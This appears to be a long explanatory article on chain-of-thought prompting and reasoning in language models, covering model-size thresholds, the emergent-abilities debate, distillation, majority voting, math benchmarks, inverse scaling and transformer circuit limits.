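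The kinds of question that benefit from step-by-step reasoning have changed less than the method. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on questions from the American law school entrance exam with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose from 95.4% to 97.9%. It gained 3.9 points on logical reasoning but only 0.2 on reading comprehension, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-5 gained 3.8 points on logical reasoning and 2.7 on reading comprehension.

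## Why the gains appeared mainly in large models

Wei and colleagues reported that chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy only in models with about 100 billion parameters and lowered it in most models with fewer than 10 billion. They listed the cost of running the larger models as a limitation of their method. However, their results for individual models only roughly matched these size thresholds, and other researchers soon got much smaller models to benefit from written steps.

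### Results by model size

In the following table, each cell gives the score with standard prompting and then the score with eight chain-of-thought exemplars:

| Model | Parameters | GSM8K | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% → 2.4% | 4.5% → 2.8% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% → 46.9% | 33.8% → 91.7% |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% → 1.6% | 5.2% → 2.4% |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7% → 8.2% | 8.7% → 32.4% |
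| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% → 14.3% | 7.6% → 44.9% |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1% → 4.4% | 5.0% → 10.7% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% → 4.1% | 4.2% → 15.8% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% → 29.9% | 7.3% → 73.7% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% → 56.9% | 42.2% → 94.7% |

All seven models below 10 billion parameters did worse on GSM8K with a chain of thought than without one (the table leaves out the four smallest). The losses were small because these models could solve hardly any problems either way. The smallest PaLM solved about 11 fewer of the 1,319 problems, a difference that could easily be chance. But on MultiArith, the same model did almost four times as well when it wrote out steps.

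PaLM began to benefit from a chain of thought below 100 billion parameters. At 62 billion, a chain of thought tripled its score on GSM8K and multiplied its score on MultiArith by ten. The size at which the steps began to help also varied with the task. On the sports questions, a chain of thought raised the 8-billion-parameter PaLM's score from 55.1% to 75.2%, while on SVAMP the 62-billion-parameter version did slightly worse with a chain of thought (46.7%, compared with 48.2% without one).

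PaLM's scores don't show a sudden jump either. Each of the two larger versions was roughly eight times the size of the one before, and the GSM8K score with a chain of thought rose by 26 points and then by 27. Plotted against size on a logarithmic scale, the three scores lie almost on a straight line, though three models are too few to establish the shape of the curve.

GPT-3's jump looks much sharper, partly because Wei and colleagues compared different generations of the model. The small versions came from OpenAI's first instruction-trained series, while the large one was the newer text-davinci-002. Kojima and colleagues tested both generations on MultiArith with the same kind of exemplars. In the first series, the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored 3.8% and the 175-billion-parameter model scored 36.8%, while text-davinci-002 scored 93.0%. More than half of the apparent effect of size therefore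 came from a change in training.

Kojima and colleagues also tried "Let's think step by step" on MultiArith with five other models, ranging from GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, to OPT, with 13 billion. None scored above 4% with or without the sentence. On GSM8K, the sentence raised the 62-billion-parameter PaLM's score only from 7.0% to 10.5%, whereas worked examples had tripled its score. So how large a model had to be to benefit depended on how much guidance the prompt contained.

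### What the smaller models got wrong

To learn what a larger model does better, Wei and colleagues read 45 wrong solutions by the 62-billion-parameter PaLM and checked which of the problems the largest PaLM could solve.

| Type of error | Number | Example from the 62-billion-parameter model | Solution by the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | 20 | Tracy cuts 4 feet of wire into 6-inch pieces. 4 × 6 = 24 pieces. | 4 feet are 48 inches. 48 ÷ 6 = 8 pieces. |
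| One step missing | 18 | Four schools each send two teams of 5 players, with a coach for each team. 40 players + 4 coaches = 44 people. | Each school sends 10 players and 2 coaches. 4 × 12 = 48 people. |
| Other | 7 | Invented facts, repeated text, mixed-up symbols | |

The largest model fixed a substantial share of the errors of every type. Its GSM8K score was 27 points higher, so it must have solved at least 38% of the problems that the smaller model failed. The spread across error types is more informative, because it shows that the improvement was not confined to one skill, such as arithmetic. Wei and colleagues concluded that several abilities probably improve with size, though they noted that larger models usually get more training too.

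Models smaller than these had more basic problems. Even on the last-letter task, the 8-billion-parameter LaMDA got only about 11% of the names right, compared with 77.5% for the largest version.

Smaller models were also weak at arithmetic. Google's UL2 solved 19.1% of the MAWPS problems with a chain of thought, and 42.7% when a program redid its calculations, because it had often set up the right calculation but got the wrong result. On GSM8K, the same correction raised its score only from 4.4% to 6.9%, so it rarely set up the right calculation on those problems.

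Some small models repeated themselves or reasoned without reaching a conclusion, so they never gave an answer that a program could read. On StrategyQA, where guessing yes or no would score about 50%, the smallest GPT-3 model scored 20.6% with standard prompting and 0.9% with a chain of thought. A score as low as 0.9% suggests that the model hardly ever gave a usable answer. Some of the drop in accuracy that Wei and colleagues measured therefore came from missing answers rather than wrong ones.

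### Emergent abilities and how to measure them

The finding soon became part of a larger debate about emergent abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not predict such an ability. They also applied the term to techniques that do not help, or even do harm, until a model is large enough.

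Wei, Tay and colleagues list several ways of writing out steps, which required models of very different sizes. A scratchpad helped with eight-digit addition in a fine-tuned model of 40 million parameters. Chain-of-thought exemplars for math problems required 68 billion parameters, and "Let's think step by step" required 175 billion. They stressed that the size needed for an ability is not fixed and that better data or training might lower it.

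Unpredictable jumps would be a concern for safety too, since a larger model might acquire a dangerous ability without warning. But Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps mostly come from the way researchers score the answers. A model may get steadily better at predicting each token, while a test gives it credit only if the whole answer is right. If an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, then

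probability of a correct answer = pᴸ

The same formula works for a solution with L steps, all of which must be right. Here is what happens as the accuracy of each step rises evenly:

| Accuracy per step | One step | Four steps | Eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 60% | 13.0% | 1.7% |
| 70% | 70% | 24.0% | 5.8% |
| 80% | 80% | 41.0% | 16.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 65.6% | 43.0% |

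On eight-step problems, raising per-step accuracy from 50% to 70% adds about 5 points to the final score, while raising it from 70% to 90% adds 37. Someone who sees only the final scores might think that the ability appeared suddenly. A small test strengthens this false impression because, with 100 problems, the weakest model in the table has a 68% chance of solving none and would then seem to lack the ability completely.

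Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the usual scoring but used many more problems, even the small models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, involved one of two all-or-nothing scores.

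Wei, Tay and colleagues had already acknowledged that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual progress, but objected that it does not explain why the intermediate steps become better than chance. They also pointed to jumps on multiple-choice tests, where an answer is a single choice. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that such tests are all-or-nothing too, because a model gets no credit for raising the probability of the right option until it becomes the most probable one. When they scored LaMDA on those probabilities instead, the jumps disappeared.

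*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by pre-training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, instead of by size. On two multiple-choice collections, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level, even when the researchers scored the probabilities the models gave to the answers. In October 2026, the textbook-style account in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the sudden emergence of abilities as contested.

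The objection about scoring explains the late rise in chain-of-thought scores well, and PaLM's even gains are consistent with it. But it does not account for the finding that writing out steps made small models worse. Wei and colleagues scored direct answers and chains of thought on the same questions in the same all-or-nothing way, so scoring alone cannot explain the difference between the two.

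The formula suggests how a gradual rise in p, the model's accuracy on each step, can change a chain of thought from lowering scores to raising them. Suppose a model gets 4% of four-step problems right when it answers directly, perhaps by guessing from the numbers in the question. A chain of thought will do better only if p⁴ is greater than 4%, which requires the model to get each step right more than about 45% of the time. For eight-step problems with the same direct accuracy, the threshold is about 67%. Real steps are not independent, and direct answers also improve with model size, so these figures only illustrate the principle.

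### Code and instructions

Models of similar size differed widely, so size was not the only factor. With chain-of-thought prompting, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM solved 73.7% of MultiArith, while the 68-billion-parameter LaMDA solved only 32.4%. On GSM8K, the same PaLM model scored twice as high as the largest LaMDA, which had more than twice as many parameters.

One popular explanation was training on computer code. A program breaks a task into explicit steps, so a model trained on many programs might learn to do the same in words. Wei, Tay and colleagues noted that PaLM was trained on more code than LaMDA. Codex, which OpenAI had trained on code, got the best GSM8K score in the experiments by Wei and colleagues. But PaLM also had more multilingual training data and split numbers into single digits, which makes arithmetic easier. Nobody had retrained PaLM without the code, because that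 would have cost too much.

The models also differed in how much computation was used to train them. Wei, Tay and colleagues estimated that the 62-billion-parameter PaLM took about 2.9 × 10²³ calculations to train, more than twice as many as the 68-billion-parameter LaMDA and nearly as many as the full GPT-3. By this measure, this PaLM was already a large model, so the comparison is consistent with the code hypothesis but gives it little independent support.

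Instruction training had a clearer effect, but in 2022 only on large models. When the prompt included the trigger sentence, instruction training more than doubled the MultiArith score of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but raised the 6.7-billion-parameter version's score only from 2.3% to 3.3%. Instructions can get a model to write out steps, but writing them doesn't help a model that gets most of them wrong.

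### A small model that learned from its own reasoning

A more direct approach was to train small models on reasoning itself. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, did this with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They needed only about ten worked examples and a large set of questions with known answers. Their procedure repeats a loop:

1. The model writes reasoning and an answer for each question, with the worked examples in the prompt.
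2. For each question it gets wrong, the model sees the right answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it.
3. A program keeps only the reasoning that ends in the right answer and removes the hints.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on this collection and start again with the improved version.

This is close to reinforcement learning, which developers later used to train reasoning models, because only successful attempts influence the model. GPT-J's scores were as follows:

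| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| Chain-of-thought exemplars | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, the trained GPT-J nearly matched the 73.0% scored by a GPT-3 about 30 times its size that other researchers had fine-tuned on answers alone. But a model can pick the correct option out of five for a bad reason, and the program would keep that reasoning. Lucky guesses are less likely on GSM8K, where the score more than tripled but remained low.

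The method also needs a model that already has some ability. GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit additions right from scratchpad examples in the prompt, but after one round of training with hints it got 32% right. GPT-2 was too weak for the method to work even on addition. A later variant, Quiet-STaR, trained a model to write short thoughts while reading ordinary web text. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), it raised the 7-billion-parameter Mistral's score on GSM8K from 5.9% to 10.9% without training on the benchmark.

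### Small models that learned from large ones

Small models made larger gains when they learned from a stronger model's solutions, a method called distillation. In *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (2022), Magister, Mallinson and colleagues gave the largest PaLM the correct answers to GSM8K's training problems and had it write out solutions. They discarded the solutions that were still wrong and fine-tuned T5, an older Google model with 11 billion parameters, on the remaining 5,337.

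T5 then solved 22.0% of the test problems, compared with 8.1% after training on answers alone. With a calculator, it solved 38.2%. A calculator had added less than 2 points to PaLM's score, so arithmetic was a much bigger obstacle for T5. A T5 with 220 million parameters, trained on the same solutions, matched the 11-billion-parameter version trained on answers alone.

Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, used solutions that text-davinci-002 had written after "Let's think step by step". Their results for a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 show which tasks benefited:

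| Task | Trigger sentence, no training | Trained on answers | Trained on steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 15.3% | 14.4% | 60.4% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 31.1% | 33.8% | 64.4% |
| MultiArith | 5.0% | 15.0% | 33.3% |
| GSM8K | 2.4% | 6.1% | 6.8% |
| SVAMP | 1.3% | 20.7% | 12.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.0% | 76.2% | 56.8% |

On the object-tracking task, the small model did better than its teacher, which scored 50.2%. Even a model with 300 million parameters learned the coin-flip task almost perfectly. But on SVAMP and CommonsenseQA, training on steps gave worse results than training on answers. Much like the large models, the small model gained on tasks that take several steps and lost on others. When Ho and colleagues trained it on up to 64 different solutions to each problem, its MultiArith score rose to 53.3%.

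*Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning* (2023) examined how such gains vary with model size. Before training on written reasoning, larger T5 models were no better at chain-of-thought reasoning than smaller ones, a flat curve that had made the ability look emergent. After that training, their scores rose steadily with the logarithm of their size. The paper concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning may not be an emergent ability.

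Newer small models score much higher. Mathstral and Llama-3.1-8B, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, have each solved more than 80% of GSM8K problems without exemplars, well above the largest PaLM's score with exemplars. They were trained on far more mathematics and worked solutions than the small models of 2022, and some of that material may have closely resembled the benchmark.

### What the threshold measured

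The 2022 threshold was roughly the size at which the general training of the time made a model's individual steps reliable enough for a prompted chain of thought to beat its direct answer. That size was larger for longer problems and smaller with exemplars or better training. Models below the threshold could still use written steps if they were trained to, as a scratchpad had already helped a model with 40 million parameters.

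Larger models still do better with the same training, especially when the reasoning steps depend on facts. T5 did not improve on StrategyQA when trained on PaLM's reasoning (67.2%, compared with 68.1% after training on answers), and Magister and colleagues suspected that it had too little knowledge of the world. For example, a small model can learn to compare the density of a pear with that of water, but it also needs to have learned which is denser.

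## Earlier benchmark failures reconsidered

By the end of 2022, models were doing well on several tests that had recently seemed out of reach. Writing out steps helped, but so did new training data, better ways of choosing among a model's answers, and the information that examples added to the prompt. The importance of each factor varied a good deal between benchmarks.

### The GSM8K extrapolation

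In October 2021, Cobbe and colleagues published GSM8K, a set of math problems, all of which a bright middle-school student should be able to solve. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on the training problems and gave each model one attempt at each test problem. Assuming that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of model size, they estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80% of the problems. They also estimated that GPT-3 itself would need at least a hundred times as much training data to reach that score.

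These models already wrote out their solutions, and the 6-billion-parameter model had done much worse when trained to give only the answer. The later failure of the extrapolation is therefore not evidence that written steps help. The extrapolation assumed that only size would change, while the kind of model, the training problems and the single attempt at each problem would stay the same.

In the same paper, Cobbe and colleagues exceeded the trend by allowing more attempts at each problem. They trained a second model, called a verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. The first model then wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the verifier picked one. With this method, the 6-billion-parameter model slightly outscored the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then fell, probably because a larger pool is more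 likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rates too highly.

### Majority voting

A simpler method needs no verifier. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, gave models the usual chain-of-thought exemplars but had them write 40 solutions to each problem. A program picked each token at random according to the model's probabilities, instead of always taking the most probable one, so the solutions differed. The final answer was the most common one. If the solutions end in the answers a₁, …, aₘ, the method chooses

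the answer a for which the number of i with aᵢ = a is largest

Voting can succeed even when most solutions are wrong, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over seven other answers. Among 40 solutions, the right answer gets about 12 votes and each wrong answer about 4. But if the model gives the same wrong answer 40% of the time, adding more votes makes that answer more likely to win.

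The following table sets the results on GSM8K against the extrapolation:

| Model and method | Parameters | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, fine-tuned, one attempt | 175 billion | 35% |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned, with a verifier | 175 billion each | 55% |
| PaLM, eight exemplars, one attempt | 540 billion | 56.5% |
| PaLM, eight exemplars, majority of 40 | 540 billion | 74.4% |
| Codex, eight exemplars, majority of 40 | 175 billion | 78.0% |
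| *TinyGSM*, fine-tuned, with a verifier | 1.3 billion | 81.5% |
| Extrapolation from 2021 | 10,000,000 billion | 80% |

Codex, at the same size as the original GPT-3, came within two points of the target. The small model in *TinyGSM* exceeded it with less than a millionth of the projected parameters. Suitable training data provided much of the improvement that was projected to require a larger model. The *TinyGSM* model trained on problems and Python solutions that GPT-3.5-turbo, a later OpenAI model, had written in the style of GSM8K, and this raised its score from 44.6% to 68.2% before the verifier was added.

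Voting helped less where the model had little ability. UL2, with 20 billion parameters, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. PaLM gained 12.5 points on AQuA's algebra problems but 1.7 on CommonsenseQA. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model had given to the solution, adjusted for length. On GSM8K, weighted voting scored 74.1%, almost the same as unweighted voting, because the model gave its right and wrong solutions similar probabilities. Voting also needs short answers that a program can compare, so it does not directly apply to essays.

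### Competition mathematics

On harder mathematics, the first attempt at written steps had made matters worse. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, each with a full solution. An algebra problem of middling to high difficulty asks where a line parallel to y = 4x + 6 crosses the y-axis if it passes through (5, 10). (The answer is −10.)

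Hendrycks and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on exercises with solutions, then on MATH. They used two formats, one with the final answer directly after the problem and one with a full solution first, so they could test the same model both ways. The largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 6.9% of the test problems when it answered directly and 5.3% when it wrote a solution first. They suspected a snowball effect, in which one early mistake makes the rest of the solution go wrong.

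The model was also poor at using correct steps. When the researchers gave a 0.7-billion-parameter GPT-2 a correct solution with only the final answer missing, it still got only about 40% right. The original GPT-3 was not tested on working in steps. For lack of space, its prompt contained eight problems with answers only, and it scored 5.2% with its output limited to 20 tokens.

Hendrycks and colleagues projected that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% accuracy if the trend continued. A number that large follows from the scores of their smallest and largest GPT-2 models. Accuracy rose from 5.4% to 6.9% as size grew fifteenfold, or about 1.3 points for every tenfold increase. At that rate, another 33 points would take 26 more tenfold increases. A difference of 1.5 points was a weak basis for so long a projection, and the researchers concluded that progress would require new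 methods. They also expected written solutions to become useful once models made fewer mistakes in them, since a few forward passes might not be enough for a hard problem.

A model passed 40% fifteen months later. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, presented Minerva, a version of PaLM that they had trained further on web pages and scientific papers full of mathematics. Earlier data cleaning had often stripped out formulas, whereas their process kept them. The prompt contained four MATH problems with full solutions. Their results make it possible to separate two of the three ingredients:

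| Method | MATH, 62 billion | MATH, 540 billion | GSM8K, 62 billion | GSM8K, 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM with written steps | 4.4% | 8.8% | 33.0% | 56.5% |
| Minerva (with mathematical training) | 27.6% | 33.6% | 52.4% | 58.8% |
| Minerva with majority voting | 43.4% | 50.3% | 68.5% | 78.5% |

For the largest model, mathematical training added 25 points on MATH and voting added another 17, while on GSM8K the training added only 2 points and voting another 20. PaLM apparently had the knowledge needed for grade-school problems and lost points on them mainly through unreliable solutions, but it lacked much of what competition problems require. This comparison depends on model size, though, since the 62-billion-parameter version gained 19 points on GSM8K from the training, perhaps because it had more to learn and was trained on four times as much of the new material as the largest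 model.

The contribution of the written steps is harder to determine, because Lewkowycz and colleagues did not report Minerva's score on MATH when it answered directly. PaLM's 8.8% shows that steps without mathematical training were not enough, but whether the training would have worked without steps is unknown. The new material was full of derivations, so much of its benefit may have depended on letting the model write one.

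Familiarity with MATH's format explains little of the gain. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter PaLM on MATH's training problems raised its score from 1.5% to at most 5.6%, while the broader mathematical training raised it to 14.1%. Memorized solutions do not seem to explain it either. The researchers took 100 problems that the model had answered correctly with the most votes, searched the web pages in the training data for similar passages, and found none of the problems in the 250 closest matches. Changing the wording or the numbers in 20 other problems did not consistently lower accuracy.

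The 62-billion-parameter model sometimes reached correct answers through faulty or incomplete reasoning. After reading its solutions to 100 problems, the researchers estimated that this was true of 8% of its correct answers overall and 30% of those at the hardest level. For a human comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues had given university students 20 problems from the benchmark. One who disliked mathematics got 8 right in an hour, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18.

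Researchers have since moved on to Olympiad problems. *MathNet* (2026) collected 30,676 of them from 47 countries and, in April 2026, reported scores of 78.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 69.3% for GPT-5.

### Tasks selected for their difficulty

BIG-Bench is a collection of 204 tasks contributed by 450 authors, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). In 2022, Suzgun and colleagues selected 23 tasks on which no model had beaten the average human rater, and called this set of 6,511 questions BIG-Bench Hard. Some tasks are algorithmic, such as working out whether "not ((not not True))" is true or false, and others depend on language or everyday knowledge, such as recommending a film.

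Li, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Chain of Code*, tested text-davinci-003, a successor to the GPT-3 version that Kojima and colleagues had used. With three exemplars from the same task, the model scored 55% when it answered directly and 72% with a chain of thought, compared with 68% for the average human rater. It reached 84% when it wrote code and a program ran the parts it could. A version of Google's PaLM 2 improved from 49% to 61% with a chain of thought, still below the human average.

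Suzgun and colleagues kept tasks that models had failed under the prompts of the time, which left a lot of room for another kind of prompt to help. The gains also differed greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023), the improvement for Codex came mostly from the algorithmic tasks. On language tasks, Codex improved little or got worse.

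By 2025, leading models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, and developers had largely stopped reporting results on it. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) identified several weaknesses that had made the older benchmark easier than it looked. Eight of its 23 tasks have only two possible answers, and most questions are short and need few steps. Some tasks also have shortcuts, such as one about identifying shapes from drawing commands, where the answer is "triangle" whenever the command for a straight line appears three times.

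Kazemi and colleagues replaced every task with a harder one and kept revising the new tasks until two reference models each scored below 70%. On average, the best general-purpose model then solved 23.9% of the new questions, and the best reasoning model solved 54.2%. So the original benchmark had become easy, but models trained to reason at length still had a large advantage on harder tasks of the same kinds.

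### Tasks on which larger models did worse

On a few tasks, larger models had scored lower than smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find such tasks, gave awards to eleven of more than 80 submissions. The organizers tested models with up to 280 billion parameters.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, repeated the tests on PaLM, which had taken about five times as much computation to train as any of those models. They used the contest's prompts and had PaLM answer directly, without written steps. On six of the eleven tasks, accuracy fell with size at first and then rose. On one it rose throughout, and on four the largest model still did worse than smaller ones. Size alone had therefore reversed several of the downward trends.

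"Inverse scaling can become U-shaped" suggested that tasks on which medium-sized models do worse than both small and large ones contain a distractor, an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. Hindsight Neglect, for example, asks whether a bet was a good decision. A bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10 loses $89 on average, so it is a bad bet even if the player happens to win. Under this explanation, a small model would guess because it can judge neither the bet nor its outcome, a medium-sized model would judge the bet by its outcome, and a large model would work out the average. The researchers called the explanation speculative and did not test it.

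They then gave the models one solved example, with or without reasoning. These are the scores of the largest PaLM on eight of the tasks:

| Task | Tempting mistake | No added example | Example with answer only | Example with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation QA | Ignoring the word "not" | 40.0% | 61.7% | 89.0% |
| Into the Unknown | Choosing information already given | 36.7% | 47.5% | 83.4% |
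| Pattern Matching Suppression | Continuing a pattern that should be broken | 0.1% | 0.2% | 52.2% |
| Memo Trap | Finishing a famous quotation as usual | 40.2% | 65.9% | 82.5% |
| Redefine | Using a symbol's ordinary meaning | 44.1% | 65.3% | 71.4% |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judging a bet by its outcome | 88.3% | 86.7% | 97.1% |
| Sig Figs | Counting decimal places instead of significant figures | 59.9% | 72.8% | 32.5% |
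| Repetitive Algebra | Copying the answer of the last example | 90.6% | 79.3% | 64.5% |

On Redefine, most of the gain came from the example itself. One question tells the model to treat "998+109" as text and asks for its first digit, which is 9, although the sum begins with 1. Seeing a similar question answered makes it clearer what the question is asking for. On Into the Unknown, an example without reasoning steps brought the model only to about chance, and adding the steps raised its score by 36 points. On Sig Figs and Repetitive Algebra, adding the steps lowered the score.

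When the models reasoned in steps, accuracy broadly increased with model size on Redefine and Hindsight Neglect, but not on Pattern Matching Suppression. On that task, the 8-billion-parameter PaLM scored 87.1%, far above the largest model.

The most dramatic reversal, on the task Modus Tollens, is also the hardest to interpret. The task tests a simple inference: if rain always makes the street wet and the street is dry, it has not rained. Without an example, the 1-billion-parameter PaLM model scored 100% and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0%. Such extreme scores suggest that the right answer was always the same and that each model gave one answer to every question. When the prompt included an example with written reasoning, every model scored above 99%. An example with only the answer had left the 8-billion-parameter model at 0%, so the reasoning changed its behavior, but the model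 may have just copied the example's conclusion.

The scoring also changed. A direct answer counted as correct if the right option had the highest probability, whereas a model writing steps had to produce the exact answer in its text. This probably contributed to some of the smallest model's failures, such as a drop from 96.1% to 0.8% on a task that mainly requires repeating a sentence exactly.

The contest's organizers were more cautious about reversals, noting in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) that a trend can also turn for the worse. On a prompt injection task, where a model must ignore an instruction hidden in its input, performance first improved with model size and then declined.

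### Three explanations and their predictions

A reversal with written steps could mean that the prompt revealed an ability the model already had. It could also mean that the steps gave the model more computation, or that the prompt supplied a missing format by showing what kind of answer was wanted and how to set it out. These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions:

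| Explanation | When steps should help | What should matter little |
|---|---|---|
| An existing ability was revealed | When the model can already do each part of the task, even if the prompt does not mention the method | The choice of examples |
| Computation was added | When a problem needs several operations in a row, and not when it needs only one | The examples, as long as the model writes out its intermediate results |
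| A format was supplied | When the question leaves the task or the form of the answer unclear | Whether the reasoning in the examples is correct |

The GSM8K results fit the first two explanations well. Adding "Let's think step by step" more than tripled PaLM's score without showing it a method, so the model must have had much of the ability already. Its score rose most on problems with several steps and not at all on one-step problems, as expected under the second explanation. Both explanations can be true, because a model that can do each step may still fail at the whole problem until it has space to work through the steps in order.

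Results on the MATH benchmark show the limits of using prompts to reveal an ability. GPT-2 could not reliably finish nearly complete solutions, and PaLM failed more than nine in ten problems even with four worked examples. Minerva's mathematical training changed the model's ability instead of only revealing it.

The format explanation fits the contest tasks best. Many of them have misleading wording, and even one example without reasoning helped with several. Results on BIG-Bench Hard also support this explanation. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues replaced the reasoning in the exemplars with nonsense that still ended in the right answer. One exemplar argued that "not not True" equals "not True" because English does not permit multiple negatives. On average, Codex did nearly as well with these exemplars as with valid ones, and better than with answers only. The researchers also found mistakes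 in the published exemplars for three of the tasks.

This result rules out the idea that the model learned correct logic from the examples. The other two explanations remain possible, because a model prompted with bad logic may still write good logic and benefit from doing so. Format alone also cannot explain why voting over many solutions raised PaLM's GSM8K score by 18 points, since the model saw the same examples for every solution.

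### What a lower bound means

Wei and colleagues drew a general lesson from their chain-of-thought experiments: a model's results with standard prompting are only "a lower bound" on what it can do. Branwen had said much the same in 2020. In symbols, let A(q) be a model's accuracy with the prompt q, and let Q be the set of prompts that a tester may use. Then for any prompt q in Q,

A(q) ≤ the highest value of A over all prompts in Q

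This is true by definition, and it explains why a low score with one prompt does not show that a model lacks an ability. But the right-hand side depends on Q. If the tester may put the answer in the prompt, every model can score 100%. Finalizing the prompt before seeing the test questions prevents this, but the prompt can still contain a method for solving them, as it did in Wei and colleagues' letter and coin tasks.

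Li and colleagues ran an experiment that gives a rough idea of how much work a prompt can do. They repeated the BIG-Bench Hard tests with exemplars taken from other tasks, which show the model how to set out its reasoning but not how to solve the task at hand:

| Exemplars | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| From other tasks | 50% | 55% |
| From the same task | 55% | 72% |

From a baseline of 50%, written steps alone added 5 points, relevant examples alone added 5, and the two together added 22. The extra 12 points appeared only when the examples showed what the steps for that particular task look like. Some of this gain is help from the person who wrote the examples. Still, the 5 points from written steps alone probably understate what the model could do without such help, because unrelated examples can mislead a model, as Kojima and colleagues had found when they put commonsense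 examples before math problems.

Benchmark failures are also hard to interpret because scores depend on the number of attempts. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva solved 27.6% of MATH with one attempt and 43.4% with majority voting over multiple attempts. For 84.5% of the problems, at least one of 256 attempts ended in the right answer. Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that this figure would still exceed 68% after removing answers that were right by luck or through faulty reasoning. The model could therefore produce many more correct solutions than it usually did, but a user would need some way to recognize them.

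A benchmark score can also overstate the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure. The smallest PaLM's 100% on Modus Tollens does not show that it could reason logically, and a model can identify a triangle by counting line commands, without picturing the shape. Showing that a high score is misleading requires changing the questions, whereas a better prompt may be enough to show that a low one is.

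## What writing steps allows a transformer to compute

GPT-3 and its successors are transformers, networks that process all the tokens of a text in parallel, layer by layer. Starting in 2023, theorists proved how much more a transformer can compute when it writes intermediate tokens before its answer. Their theorems mainly concern long problems in which each step depends on the previous one.

### Five cups and a list of swaps

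Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row. The model reads a list of swaps, such as "swap the cups in positions 1 and 3", and must give the final arrangement. It can write the arrangement after each swap:

| Positions swapped | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| 1 and 2 | B C E D A |
| 2 and 5 | B A E D C |

To write a line, the model needs only the line above and the next swap. A list of 1,000 swaps takes 1,000 lines, and every token in them gets its own forward pass. Each token also goes back into the network as input, so the bottom layer can use a result that the top layer produced in an earlier pass.

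A model that answers at once must work out the final arrangement in one pass. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it can do only 96 rounds of work in sequence. It doesn't need a layer for every swap, though, because it could merge the 1,000 swaps in neighboring pairs to get 500 larger shuffles, merge those into 250, and have a single shuffle after ten rounds. Doubling the list adds only one round, but the number of layers is fixed, so a long enough list will still need more rounds than the model has layers.

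Some tasks have a shortcut. A transformer can work out whether a coin is heads up after many flips by counting the flips, which it can do across a whole text at once. Counting doesn't work for the cups, because the order of the swaps matters. Swapping positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, turns A B C into B C A, while making the same swaps in the reverse order gives C A B.

### The limits of a single pass

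To study whether the cups have some other shortcut, theorists treat a forward pass as a circuit, a network of simple gates. The depth of a circuit is the longest path from its input to its output. Two classes of problems matter most here:

- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input is. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote, and each can read any number of inputs.
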